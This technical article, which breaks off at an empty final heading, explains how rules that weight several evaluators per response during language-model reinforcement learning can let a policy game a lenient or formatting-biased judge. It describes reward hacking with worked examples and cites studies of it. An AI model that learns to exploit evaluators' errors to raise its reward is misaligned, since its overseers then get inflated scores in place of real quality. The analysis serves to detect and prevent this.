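# Risks of letting each sample choose which evaluator counts most

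## How several evaluators become one reward

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, an evaluator scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Often several evaluators score the same response, and a formula combines their scores into one number, the reward. The formula may give each evaluator a fixed weight, or it may set new weights for every response. If it sets new weights each time, the model's writing can influence which evaluator counts most.

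Suppose a developer has two language models grade answers to factual questions from 0 to 1. One judge checks the facts strictly. The other gives high marks to headings, bold text and bullet points, mostly regardless of content. The developer worries that the strict judge will reject good answers, so only the higher score counts. Four answers to one question might then score as follows (the numbers are invented).

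| Answer | Strict judge | Formatting-prone judge | Mean | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain text | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| Wrong, heavily formatted | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.9 |
| Half right, plain text | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.6 |
| Wrong, plain text | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.3 |

If the reward is the mean score, the correct answer ranks first. If it is the higher score, the wrong but well-formatted answer ranks first, and the strict judge's 0.2 has no effect on that answer's reward.

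Judges of the second type are easy to find. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, showed five models pairs of answers with identical content, one in markdown (the simple markup behind bold text and lists) and one in plain prose. The share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose was between +0.40 and +0.76 for four of the judges and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Markdown might be easier to read, so two people also judged 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while the four biased judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Thirty pairs is a small check, and all five models are old. Still, a developer who picked two judges from that list could easily end up with one that formatting sways and one that it hardly does. Reward models, explained below, have similar weaknesses. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports strong biases toward bold text and lists, and *Debiasing Reward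 Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adds length, paragraph breaks and exclamation marks.

### What does the scoring

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy maps a situation to probabilities over actions. For a language model, the situation is the prompt, and the whole response usually counts as one action with one reward (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The policy therefore assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt, and training moves probability from some responses to others.

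An evaluator is anything that scores a response during training. A reward model is one common type: a language model with a final layer that outputs a single number instead of text. Developers fit it to human choices between pairs of responses, usually on the assumption that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. Only the difference enters. Adding 5 to every score changes none of the predicted choices, so the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. This matters as soon as there are two of them. Unless someone first puts both on a common scale, "the higher score counts" may just mean that the model with the higher offset always wins.

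A language-model judge needs no such fitting. It is a general-purpose model given written grading instructions, often a rubric, which is a list of criteria for the specific prompt. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, a judge scores a report from 0 to 4 on each criterion, and the rubric reward is a weighted average of the rescaled scores.

A verifier accepts or rejects, usually by comparing the response with a known answer or by running a test. The setup in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) is typical: the reward is 1 if the model's answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. (Some papers also call a rubric judge a verifier. Here the word has only the narrower sense.)

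One reason to use several evaluators is that they are good at different things. A verifier can check the answer to an equation but cannot grade an essay. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that even in mathematics, a developer may want to reward style, consistency or the length of the reasoning as well as correctness. The full reward in *DEEPRUBRIC* gives a weight of 0.5 to the rubric score, 0.2 to format, 0.2 to citation quality and 0.1 to the use of search. These weights are the same for every report, so nothing the agent writes can change them.

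The other reason to combine evaluators is the hope that their errors will cancel. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained groups of reward models, typically five, on identical data with different random seeds and combined their scores. If five evaluators make independent errors of equal variance, the error of their mean has a fifth of that variance. But if all the evaluators overrate the same response, averaging doesn't remove the error, and comparing their scores doesn't reveal it. Even evaluators from different companies can share an error. In Soumik's test, four judges from three companies favored markdown. Coste and colleagues also note that averaging doesn't stop a policy from exploiting a response that only one member of the group overrates, so they also tried using the lowest score.

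### How a reward changes the policy

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a simple example of how rewards train a model. For each prompt, the current model writes a group of responses, 64 in that work, and each response gets a reward. The algorithm computes a response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The advantage is positive for responses with above-average rewards and negative for those with below-average rewards. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens (words or pieces of words) in above-average responses more likely and those in below-average responses less likely, in proportion to the advantage. It repeats this with new responses over many batches of prompts.

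If the four answers in the table form one group and the reward is the mean score, their advantages in row order are +1.10, +0.42, +0.08 and −1.61, so the correct answer is reinforced most. If the reward is the higher score, the advantages are +0.65, +1.09, −0.22 and −1.53. The wrong, formatted answer is then reinforced most, and the half-right plain answer, which the mean slightly reinforced, becomes less likely. The formatted answer also gains under the mean, because averaging weakens the second judge's error without removing it.

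The update doesn't depend on which evaluator gave the reward. A 0.9 from the strict judge has the same effect as a 0.9 from the judge swayed by formatting. Either way, whatever feature of the response earned the score becomes more common.

Because advantages are relative to the group, rare successes also get large ones. If a verifier accepts half of 64 responses, each accepted response has an advantage of +1, but if it accepts only one, that response has an advantage of about +7.9. As Lambert describes, this helps on the hardest prompts, where a few correct answers can give a strong training signal. But if the one accepted response is wrong, it gets the same +7.9.

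### What the KL penalty does

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The usual measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, take responses from the current policy, work out for each the logarithm of its current probability divided by its starting probability, and average. The result is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Training then maximizes

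average reward − β × KL divergence,

where β, the KL coefficient, sets the strength of the penalty. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point.

This problem has an exact solution, and Lambert gives the derivation. Write π(y) for the probability of response y under the policy, π₀(y) for its starting probability and r(y) for its reward. Dividing the objective by −β turns maximizing it into minimizing the average of

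log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − r(y)/β.

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the two terms merge into log[π(y) / (π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β))]. The expression under π(y) is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to 1 over all responses. Call its sum Z and divide by it. What remains to minimize is the KL divergence between π and the rescaled distribution, minus log Z, which the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore

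π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Each response's final probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β). Physicists call this the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and control theorists derived the same form in the 2000s. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

Z cancels when we compare two responses. Suppose the starting policy writes the wrong, formatted answer a tenth as often as the correct, plain one, and β is 0.04. Under the mean, the correct answer's reward is higher by 0.1, and exp(0.1/0.04) is about 12, so at the optimum the ratio of formatted to correct answers falls from 1/10 to about 1/120. Under the higher-score rule, the formatted answer's reward is higher by 0.1 instead, so the ratio rises to about 1.2, and the model gives the wrong answer more often than the correct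 one.

With β at 0.4 the factor is only 1.28, and neither rule changes much. That is protection of a sort, but it holds back good changes as much as bad ones, because the formula contains the reward and nothing about why the reward is high. It also makes familiar tricks cheap. A chat model already produces bold text and lists all the time, so it need not move far from its starting point to produce more. (Real training stops short of the optimum, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the scale of the reward, so these figures show the direction and rough size of the effect. They do not predict a training run. *DeepSeekMath* also used a coefficient of 0.04, but on that different scale.)

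### When the reward rises and the quality does not

A false positive is a bad response that an evaluator accepts, and a false negative is a good one that it rejects. For graded scores, the equivalents are overrating and underrating. Both do harm, but training makes false positives more frequent and false negatives less frequent, because it makes accepted responses more common and rejected ones rarer.

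An evaluator's errors matter more when they depend on something the policy can control. If a verifier misfires at random on 5% of responses, no style of writing earns more reward from the misfires than any other, and over many samples they mostly add noise. If it misfires whenever a response has a certain format, the policy can learn that format. This distinction matters for claims that training tolerates bad rewards, such as the one in the subtitle of *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* ("LLM Post-training is Robust to Erroneous Rewards").

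In reward hacking, the policy systematically raises its reward without raising the quality that the reward stands for. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, describe it as the policy exploiting errors in a proxy, a measurable substitute for what the developer wants. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns that judges' biases invite reward hacking when developers use the judges as reward models. The update rule in the previous paragraphs is enough to explain this behavior without assuming that the model intends to cheat.

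The standard picture of reward hacking goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment, trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, and then optimized policies against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. In their setup, a KL penalty worked much like stopping early, in that it did not improve the gold score a policy reached at a given distance from its starting point.

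*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measured how much a policy can gain from optimizing a proxy, in a larger version of the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the KL divergence allowed or the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, whichever is smaller. The paper proves bounds of this form for a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, and the law also fit the experiments closely. Once the number of comparisons is the limit, doubling the attainable gain requires raising that number to roughly its fourth power, and optimizing harder against the same proxy only adds risk.

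A gold model is one example of a reference measure of quality, which developers keep out of the training reward so that the policy cannot optimize against it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more recent version, in which one evaluator supplied the reward and a panel of three frontier judges scored the results only afterwards. Even with a stronger evaluator in training, judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. The rubric was probably the weak point, and adding more judges with the same rubric would not have exposed it.

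## Which weighting rules let a response influence its own evaluator

Most weighting rules have the form

R(x, y) = w₁·s₁(x, y) + … + w_J·s_J(x, y),

where x is the prompt, y the response, J the number of evaluators, s_j the score from evaluator j and w_j its weight. Papers call their rules "adaptive", "dynamic" or "routing", and these labels are little help in judging the risk. It is more useful to ask what the weights depend on and which way they move.

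Evaluator weights can be fixed, or they can depend on the prompt, the state of training (batch averages or the results of past steps) or the response itself. Tracing each quantity in the formula for w_j back to where the training program computes it shows which case applies. If the weights are set before the policy writes its response, that response cannot change them. If the program computes them from a group of responses, each response influences them, but the whole group gets the same weights. If it computes them separately for every response, two answers to the same prompt can get different weights.

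A weighting rule has a positive sign if raising one evaluator's score for a response, with the other scores fixed, raises that evaluator's weight, and a negative sign if it lowers the weight. Softmax weights, proportional to exp(s_j/τ), have a positive sign and become the max rule when τ is very small. Weights proportional to exp(−s_j/τ) have a negative sign, and only the lowest score counts when τ is very small.

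For the two judges from the previous section, the sign determines which answer gets the higher reward. With τ = 0.5 and a positive sign, the wrong but formatted answer (scores 0.2 and 0.9) gets 0.76, and the correct plain answer (0.8 and 0.5) gets 0.69. With a negative sign, they get 0.34 and 0.61. Both rules compute weights separately for each response, but only the positive sign lets an answer reduce one judge's weight by scoring high with the other.

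### Weights set by the prompt

Under prompt gating, a response cannot influence the weights used to score it. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model that scores a response on 19 objectives, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small neural network, the gate, turns the model's internal representation of the prompt into 19 non-negative weights that sum to 1. The gate was meant to give safety a large weight when a prompt invites harmful answers and a small one when it asks for help with mathematics. Its input ends at the last token of the prompt, so every response to that prompt is scored with the same weights.

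A policy can still game the scores themselves. Wang and colleagues found that most of the 19 objectives' scores rose with verbosity, so they subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each, choosing the multiple that made its correlation with verbosity zero on a reference dataset. The correlation could return if the policy's responses move away from that data.

In ArmoRM, a policy could still influence the gate's weights indirectly, because the prompt includes the earlier turns of a conversation. If training covers whole conversations, the policy has written some of those turns, and it could learn to steer toward topics whose weights favor its responses.

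### Choosing one reward model at a time

Running several large reward models on every response takes a lot of compute, so some methods use only one at a time. The chosen model has weight 1 and the others weight 0.

*LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice of reward model as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which an algorithm learns which option works best while choosing among them. The algorithm picks one of four reward models for a batch of 16 prompts. The policy writes 30 responses to each prompt, the chosen reward model ranks them, and the program forms ten pairs per prompt, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The policy trains on these pairs, and a payoff updates the algorithm's estimate for that reward model.

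The algorithm picks the reward model k with the largest value of

c·θ_k + α·√(cᵀ A_k⁻¹ c),

where c is the average numerical representation of the batch's prompts. The first term predicts the payoff, and the second is a bonus for models that the algorithm has rarely tried on such prompts. No response appears in the formula, so a response cannot change which model ranks it.

The policy's influence comes through the payoff, which is the negative of the training loss on the batch. For general instructions, the loss is that of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on preference pairs without a numerical reward. For one pair it is

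−log σ(β(ρ_w − ρ_l)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)),

where ρ is the logarithm of a response's current probability divided by its probability under the previous iteration's policy, for the preferred response (w) and the rejected one (l). For reasoning tasks, Nguyen and colleagues add the negative log-probability per token of the preferred response. They interpret a low loss as a sign that the reward model's rankings were informative and consistent.

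The added term in this payoff clearly favors the reward model that the policy already fits. The term is small whenever the policy already gives the preferred response a high probability, even if the policy has learned nothing from the batch. In these experiments, a reward model's score for a response is the log-probability it assigns to that response, so a reward model that resembles the policy will tend to rank the policy's likeliest responses first. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the bandit could spuriously favor a reward model built on the same model as the policy.

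By contrast, the DPO loss is log 2 for every pair at the start of an iteration, whichever reward model labeled it, because the current and previous policies are identical. The loss falls only as training moves the policy toward the preferred responses. It therefore measures how easily the policy learns a reward model's preferences and how well they agree with recent updates, but not whether they are correct. For example, a reward model that consistently prefers bullet points should be easy to learn from.

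The results are more reassuring than this argument. On three reasoning benchmarks, Llama-3-8B averaged 76.3% when trained with LASeR, against 74.9% with the one of the four reward models ranked highest on a public leaderboard and 73.7% with the mean of all four scores. On mathematical prompts the bandit used Qwen, one of the stronger models at reasoning, about half the time. A payoff based on whether the preferred answers were correct did worse than one based on the loss (73.9% against 76.2%). The method also still worked well with random noise added to the scores or irrelevant metrics added to the pool. But a consistent, easily learned bias would be a harder test than noise, which a payoff based on loss should screen out because it is hard to learn.

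Freezing the selector prevents a response from changing it through the loss. Nguyen and colleagues took a bandit that had finished learning on chat prompts, stopped updating it, and used it to train a new policy on the reasoning tasks. The average was 76.2%, almost the same as with continuous updates.

*Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2025) found that LASeR's algorithm often settled on a single reward model after a few batches. Wu and Lu suspect the algorithm had too few observations of each model. The policy also comes to fit whichever model has been labeling its pairs, which could reinforce the algorithm's preference for that model.

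BayesianRouter chooses a reward model for each pair of responses based on the prompt and both responses, so what the policy writes can change which reward model evaluates it. An encoder represents the prompt with each response as vectors e and e′, and a small network converts their sum and absolute difference into one vector h. For each reward model n, the router draws a weight vector w_n at random from its current estimate, so that it keeps trying uncertain options. The model with the highest h·w_n labels the pair.

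The sign is less clear, because h·w_n does not contain the reward models' scores. The router learned its starting estimates of which reward model tends to be right about each kind of pair from about 50,000 labeled pairs. These estimates steer pairs toward reliable models, whether or not those models give high scores. During training, however, the updates again use the negative DPO loss.

Wu and Lu tested these two sources of information separately by replaying 2,939 human-labeled pairs and counting how often the chosen model picked the better response.

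| Way of choosing the reward model | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| At random | 84.5% |
| Loss feedback only | 85.7% |
| Always the best single model | 87.7% |
| Labeled data only | 87.9% |
| Both (BayesianRouter) | 88.2% |

Choosing evaluators by loss feedback alone barely beat choosing at random and did worse than never switching. This method had to learn from scratch on a small set, so a longer run might help. Still, the result is more direct evidence than LASeR's benchmark scores, and it suggests that a low loss is a weak guide to which evaluator is right. Labeled data helped much more on familiar material, where the router was right 90.3% of the time, compared with 81.4% for the best single model. That advantage nearly disappeared on these unfamiliar pairs, which is a concern because training keeps moving the policy toward unfamiliar responses.

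### Weights that follow the state of training

In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on accuracy, conciseness and clarity, each scored 0 or 1 by simple rules. They proposed two methods that have the same name but belong in different classes.

One method multiplies the whole reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the latest checkpoint achieves a new best trade-off on validation data. The relative weights of the three objectives stay fixed, so no evaluator gains on another. (Under GRPO as described earlier, the factor should hardly matter at all, since dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels anything that multiplies every reward in the group.)

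The other method does change the relative weights. For each objective i it computes the gradient ∇J_i, the direction and strength with which that objective would change the model's parameters, and then

I_i = ∇J_i · (∇J₁ + … + ∇J_K),

where K is the number of objectives. It multiplies the old weight by exp(η·I_i/μ), where η and μ control the step size, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. An objective gains weight if it pulls hard and in the same direction as the others. The gradients come from the same batch that the new weights then reward, so each response has a small influence. The sign can go either way, because a higher score may bring an objective's gradient closer to the others or push it away.

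In one run, the weight on conciseness, which the model learned quickly, fell to about 0.2, and most of the weight it lost went to accuracy. With GRPO, the method matched the 83.6% accuracy of the accuracy-focused fixed weights while using 650 tokens per answer instead of 831. If several judges replaced these simple checks, though, two judges with the same bias would pull the model in the same direction, and the formula would let each raise the other's weight.

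*SAW* (2026) uses a simpler signal, the standard deviation of each reward across the batch divided by its mean. For a verifier that accepts a share p of responses, this ratio is √((1 − p)/p), which falls from 3 at a 10% acceptance rate to 0.33 at 90%. Each additional acceptance therefore lowers the verifier's weight, except the first. The ratio is undefined when the verifier has rejected everything, and the first acceptance takes it to its highest possible value, so a single false positive can give a verifier its greatest weight.

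### Weights that move toward what the policy still fails

Several recent methods give rubric criteria a negative sign. Each criterion has its own score and weight, so it acts as an evaluator even when one judge scores them all. The methods do this because easy criteria such as fluency soon reach high scores, yet fixed weights keep rewarding them.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, sample eight responses per prompt and have a judge compare them in pairs on every criterion. A first pass with fixed weights gives each response a total from its wins and losses. For each criterion the method then averages the eight responses' scores, counting high-ranking responses more, and divides by the maximum score. The result P, between 0 and 1, is the criterion's saturation. The new weight is proportional to

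(old weight) × (1 − P + ε)²,

where ε is a small constant. Apart from ε, a criterion with saturation 0.5 gets 25 times the multiplier of one with saturation 0.9.

One response can noticeably change these weights. If the eight responses form a clear ranking and every win is strong, the top response accounts for about 34% of each saturation figure. But when a response scores higher on a criterion, that criterion's weight falls for all eight responses. Under the max rule, each response would instead get its own set of weights.

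Across three models, Focal Reward beat the best fixed weights by an average of 1.4 to 2.5 points over six benchmarks. Huang and colleagues also tried a rule that counts mainly the lowest criterion score of each response. That rule also has a negative sign, but it sets weights separately for each response, and it averaged about 3 to 4 points below uniform weights. A negative sign makes it harder for a response to gain from one generous evaluator, but doesn't guarantee a good training signal.

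Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CompoWorld*, use a similar rule to train agents on tasks that span several services, such as a calendar and a mailbox. If a share p_j of the eight attempts at a task meets criterion j, its weight is

w_j = 0.01 + (1 − p_j),

and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Each attempt can shift a pass rate by 1/8. Suppose all eight attempts meet one criterion, four meet another and only one meets the last. The weights are 0.01, 0.51 and 0.885. An attempt that meets the easy and the hardest criterion earns 0.64, and one that meets the easy and the middle criterion earns 0.37, although uniform weights would give both 0.67.

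This rewards rare false positives. If a grading error credits just one attempt with meeting the hardest criterion, that attempt gets the largest weight, and GRPO then increases its advantage further because it stands out from the group. *CompoWorld* limits this risk by checking criteria with executable tests of the final state. A language-model judge offers less protection. In the published comparison, the run with reweighting scored about 0.76 on an evaluation set at step 140, against 0.67 without it. But reinforcement learning as a whole added only 1.2 points across eight benchmarks, and most of the model's improvement came from earlier supervised training.

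*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) sorts criteria into groups by importance and type, and updates each group's weight only at the end of a training stage, so it does not use the current responses to set the weights. The logarithm of a group's weight changes by η(L_g − L̄), where η is the step size, L_g is the group's error rate, and L̄ is the average error rate over groups. Limits on the change stop an optional criterion from outweighing an essential one.

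The error rates come from a separate grading pass, which can detect failures that the training judge misses. A method that relied on the training judge instead would treat a wrongly credited criterion as mastered and reduce its weight. That would lower the reward for fooling the judge, but it would also remove the pressure to meet the requirement.

*MetaRubric* has a second weighting rule. For each criterion, the judge scores whether the response satisfies the requirement, contains the required content and supports it with evidence, and only the lowest of the three scores counts. Fan and Yoon made the rule this strict because two judges still gave credit in 82% and 70% of cases after the required content was deleted from responses. This inner rule depends on the response and has a negative sign, while the outer weights depend on past stages, so a method with several layers needs a separate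 classification for each.

### Rules that hide their weights

Some rules let a response choose its evaluator although nothing in the code is called a weight.

Normalizing rewards also lets a response influence its evaluator's weight, though this is easy to miss. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge model on four rewards. It raises a reward's explicit weight when that reward's batch average is below a target and lowers it when the average is above. But before applying these weights, the algorithm normalizes each reward separately, as GRPO does with a single reward. The effective weight is therefore the stated weight divided by the reward's standard deviation across the group, which depends on every response in it. If a verifier accepts only one response in a group, that acceptance counts for more than it would if the verifier had accepted many, even when the stated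 weights are constant.

Weighting judges by confidence can let a response reduce a strict judge's influence by leaving it unsure, even though a sure judge seems to deserve more influence. *ConfClip* (2025) has a single evaluator and multiplies its correctness reward by the policy's own confidence, computed as the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, so a correct answer earns more when the policy is surer of it. With several judges, a designer might instead weight each judge by how far its score lies from 0.5. Raising a judge's score then increases its weight if the score is above 0.5 and decreases it if the score is below. The correct plain answer from the earlier example earns 0.8 under this rule, since the formatting-prone judge gave it exactly 0.5 and gets no weight. A vague, wrong answer that the strict judge scores at 0.45 and the other judge at 0.9 earns 0.85, because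 the strict judge is unsure and gets little weight.

A second verifier that runs only after the first one rejects is the max rule in another form. The response passes if either verifier accepts it. If each wrongly accepts 5% of bad responses, independently of the other, the pair accepts 9.75% of them. Running the second verifier only after an acceptance has the opposite effect, because both must then agree. (Training results for confidence weights and for a second verifier come later.)

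The choice of evaluator is hardest to detect in preference labeling, because the DPO loss contains only the labels, not who assigned them. If the evaluator with the highest score decides each pair, the formatting-prone judge's 0.9 in the earlier example makes the wrong answer "preferred" over the correct one. If the evaluator with the largest gap between the two responses decides, the strict judge labels that pair, because its gap is 0.6 and the other judge's is 0.4. But the formatting-prone judge still decides when the wrong answer is paired with the half-right one, because its gap is then 0.5 and the strict judge's is 0.4.

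A baseline in *LASeR* comes close to this rule. For each query in a labeled dataset, it found the reward model that ranked the pair of responses correctly with the largest score gap, then trained a classifier to predict that model from the query. The labels excluded models that were confidently wrong, and the classifier used only the query. Even so, it did no better than picking a reward model at random (74.6% against 74.7%). Dropping the labels and choosing by gap during training would remove both safeguards. It would also favor models that score on larger scales. *reward-lens* (2026), which examines the internals of reward models, reports typical gaps of 4 to 10 units for a Skywork model and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM. Without rescaling, the rule would choose Skywork to label nearly every pair.

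The table applies both questions to each rule.

| Rule | What sets the weight | Sign | Can one response move it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean, fixed weights | Nothing | None | No |
| ArmoRM gate, Wang and colleagues | Prompt | None | No |
| LASeR, Nguyen and colleagues | Prompt and loss on past batches | Toward models the policy fits | Only for later batches |
| BayesianRouter, Wu and Lu | Prompt, both responses, past loss | Toward models with a good record or low loss | Yes, for its own pair |
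| Common reward factor, Lu and colleagues | Validation results | None | No |
| Gradient-based weights, Lu and colleagues | Gradients on the current batch | Either | Slightly, for the whole batch |
| *SAW* | Spread divided by mean in the batch | Negative, except at the first acceptance | Usually slightly, for the whole batch |
| Focal Reward, Huang and colleagues | Saturation in a group of eight | Negative | Yes, for the whole group |
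| *CompoWorld* | Pass rate in a group of eight | Negative | Yes, for the whole group |
| Group weights in MetaRubric, Fan and Yoon | Errors in past stages | Negative | Only for later stages |
| Lowest of three scores in MetaRubric, Fan and Yoon | The response's scores | Negative | Yes, for itself alone |
| Explicit weights in JudgePanel, Qian and colleagues | Batch average against a target | Negative | Slightly, for later steps |
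| Separate normalization of each reward | Spread in the group | Either | Yes, for the whole group |
| Weights by judge confidence | Each judge's certainty about the response | Positive above 0.5, negative below | Yes, for itself alone |
| Second verifier after a rejection | The first verifier's verdict | Positive | Yes, for itself alone |
| Highest score or largest gap labels the pair | The pair's scores | Positive | Yes, for its own pair |
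| Max rule, softmax weights | The response's scores | Positive | Yes, for itself alone |

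## How much reward a response can gain by pleasing one evaluator

Under a weighting rule with a positive sign, a response can gain more from one delighted evaluator than it loses from a disappointed one. A small example shows how much. A lenient judge and a strict judge score three possible responses to a prompt from 0 to 1. One of them is an exploit: a bad response with some feature that the lenient judge overrates. (The numbers are invented.)

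| Response | Starting probability | Lenient judge | Strict judge | Mean | Max rule | Softmax weights, τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Mediocre | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Exploit | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.525 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

The judges agree about the good and the mediocre response, so the weights don't affect those two rewards. The weights do affect the exploit's reward, so the exploit ranks well below the good response under the mean but first under the max rule.

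With softmax weights, the lenient judge's weight for the exploit is w = 1/(1 + exp(−0.85/τ)), and the reward is 0.1 + 0.85w. The exploit beats the good response's reward of 0.7 when w exceeds 0.6/0.85 ≈ 0.71, which happens when τ is below 0.85/log 2.4 ≈ 0.97. The exploit can therefore win even when the other judge still has a weight of almost 0.29. At τ = 1, which a programmer might choose by default, the exploit earns 0.695, just less than the good response.

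### The weighting premium

The weighting premium is the combined reward minus the plain mean of the same scores. It has a simple formula. If the J weights sum to 1, their average is 1/J, so the covariance of weights and scores across the evaluators is

Cov(w, s) = (1/J)·(w₁s₁ + … + w_J s_J) − (1/J)·s̄,

where s̄ is the mean score. Multiplying by J gives

premium = (w₁s₁ + … + w_J s_J) − s̄ = J · Cov(w, s).

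Under the max rule, the exploit's weights are 1 and 0, which lie 0.5 above and below their average, and its scores lie 0.425 above and below theirs. The covariance is 0.2125 and the premium is 0.425. The good response has no premium because its scores don't vary.

Fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3 also produce a premium, giving the exploit an extra 0.17. But a mirror-image exploit, which fools the strict judge and not the lenient one, would lose 0.17 under the same weights, so only fooling the lenient judge earns a premium. Under the max rule or softmax weights, the higher score always gets at least as much weight as the lower one, so the covariance between weights and scores is never negative and fooling either judge can earn a premium.

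These rules in effect reward disagreement, since the premium is zero when the judges agree. In *Helping or Herding?*, a study of groups of reward models, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) argue that the combined score should instead be lower when the models disagree, because a high score from one of them may be an error.

Adding judges widens the gap between the exploit's highest score and its mean score. If one judge gives the exploit 0.95 and all the others give it 0.1, the premium under the max rule, which is the highest score minus the mean, is 0.85·(J − 1)/J for J judges. Going from two judges to five lowers the mean from 0.525 to 0.27 but leaves the highest score at 0.95, so the premium rises from 0.425 to 0.68. The policy also has three more judges whose weaknesses it might find.

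### What the premium does to the trained policy

The reward is the mean plus the premium, so the factor exp(reward/β) in the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty splits in two:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(mean/β) · exp(premium/β).

Under the max rule, the last factor for the exploit is about 70 at β = 0.1 and about 4,900 at β = 0.05. The final probabilities are as follows.

| Rule and KL coefficient | Good | Mediocre | Exploit |
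|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39% | 60% | 1% |
| Mean, β = 0.1 | 82.5% | 17.2% | 0.4% |
| Max rule, β = 0.1 | 65.8% | 13.7% | 20.5% |
| Mean, β = 0.05 | 97.2% | 2.7% | 0.08% |
| Max rule, β = 0.05 | 20.7% | 0.6% | 78.7% |

Under the mean, halving β is an improvement because the good response becomes more likely. Under the max rule, the exploit becomes more likely than the good response once β falls below 0.25/log 39, about 0.068. A developer who watched only the reward would see steady improvement under the max rule, as the average reward rises from 0.58 before training to 0.72 at β = 0.1 and 0.90 at β = 0.05. Meanwhile, the strict judge's average score falls from 0.57 to 0.55 to 0.23.

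A low starting probability offers some protection. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out the extreme case, in which the KL penalty rules out any response that the starting policy could never write. Under the max rule, an exploit that started at one in a million would have a final share of only about 0.04% at β = 0.05, but 41% at β = 0.02.

### Softmax weights can penalize improvement

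Softmax weights look like a compromise between the mean and the max rule, but they have an odd property that neither of those has. Write S for the softmax-weighted mean:

S = w₁s₁ + … + w_J s_J, with w_j = exp(s_j/τ) / (exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(s_J/τ)).

Raising one score s_j changes S in two ways. It adds directly, at the rate w_j, and it moves the weights. The weight of evaluator j grows at the rate w_j(1 − w_j)/τ, and the weight of every other evaluator k shrinks at the rate w_j w_k/τ. Multiplying each change in weight by the corresponding score and adding them up gives w_j(s_j − S)/τ. The total slope is therefore

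∂S/∂s_j = w_j · [1 + (s_j − S)/τ].

The bracket is negative when s_j is more than τ below S. A slightly higher score from that evaluator then lowers the reward, because it shifts weight from a high score to a low one, and the resulting loss is greater than the direct gain. With two judges, this happens when their scores differ by more than about 1.28τ.

At τ = 0.2, the exploit earns a reward of 0.938, and the slope for the strict judge is −0.045. If the policy fixes part of what the strict judge dislikes and raises that judge's score from 0.1 to 0.2, the reward falls to 0.933. It keeps falling until the strict judge's score reaches 0.69, where the reward is 0.894, and it doesn't get back to 0.938 until that score passes 0.92. A policy that improves the exploit step by step would therefore lose reward most of the way, even though the lenient judge's score never changes. Under the max rule,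 the strict judge's score would have no effect on the reward over that whole range.

Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same formula for a different purpose, which was to combine the estimated values of an agent's possible actions. They showed that it can magnify differences: if every input changes by at most some amount, the output can change by more. In a test problem with two states, a learning algorithm that used it never settled on stable values. They proposed another formula, which they called mellowmax. In the notation used here it is

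L = τ · log[(exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(s_J/τ)) / J].

L also approaches the max rule for small τ and the mean for large τ. Its slope for evaluator j is exactly the softmax weight w_j, which is never negative, so a better score never lowers the reward. At the same temperature, L favors the exploit less than the softmax-weighted mean does. It ranks the exploit above the good response only when τ is below about 0.45, compared with 0.97 for the softmax-weighted mean. But L still has a positive premium whenever the evaluators disagree.

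### Optimistic and pessimistic rewards

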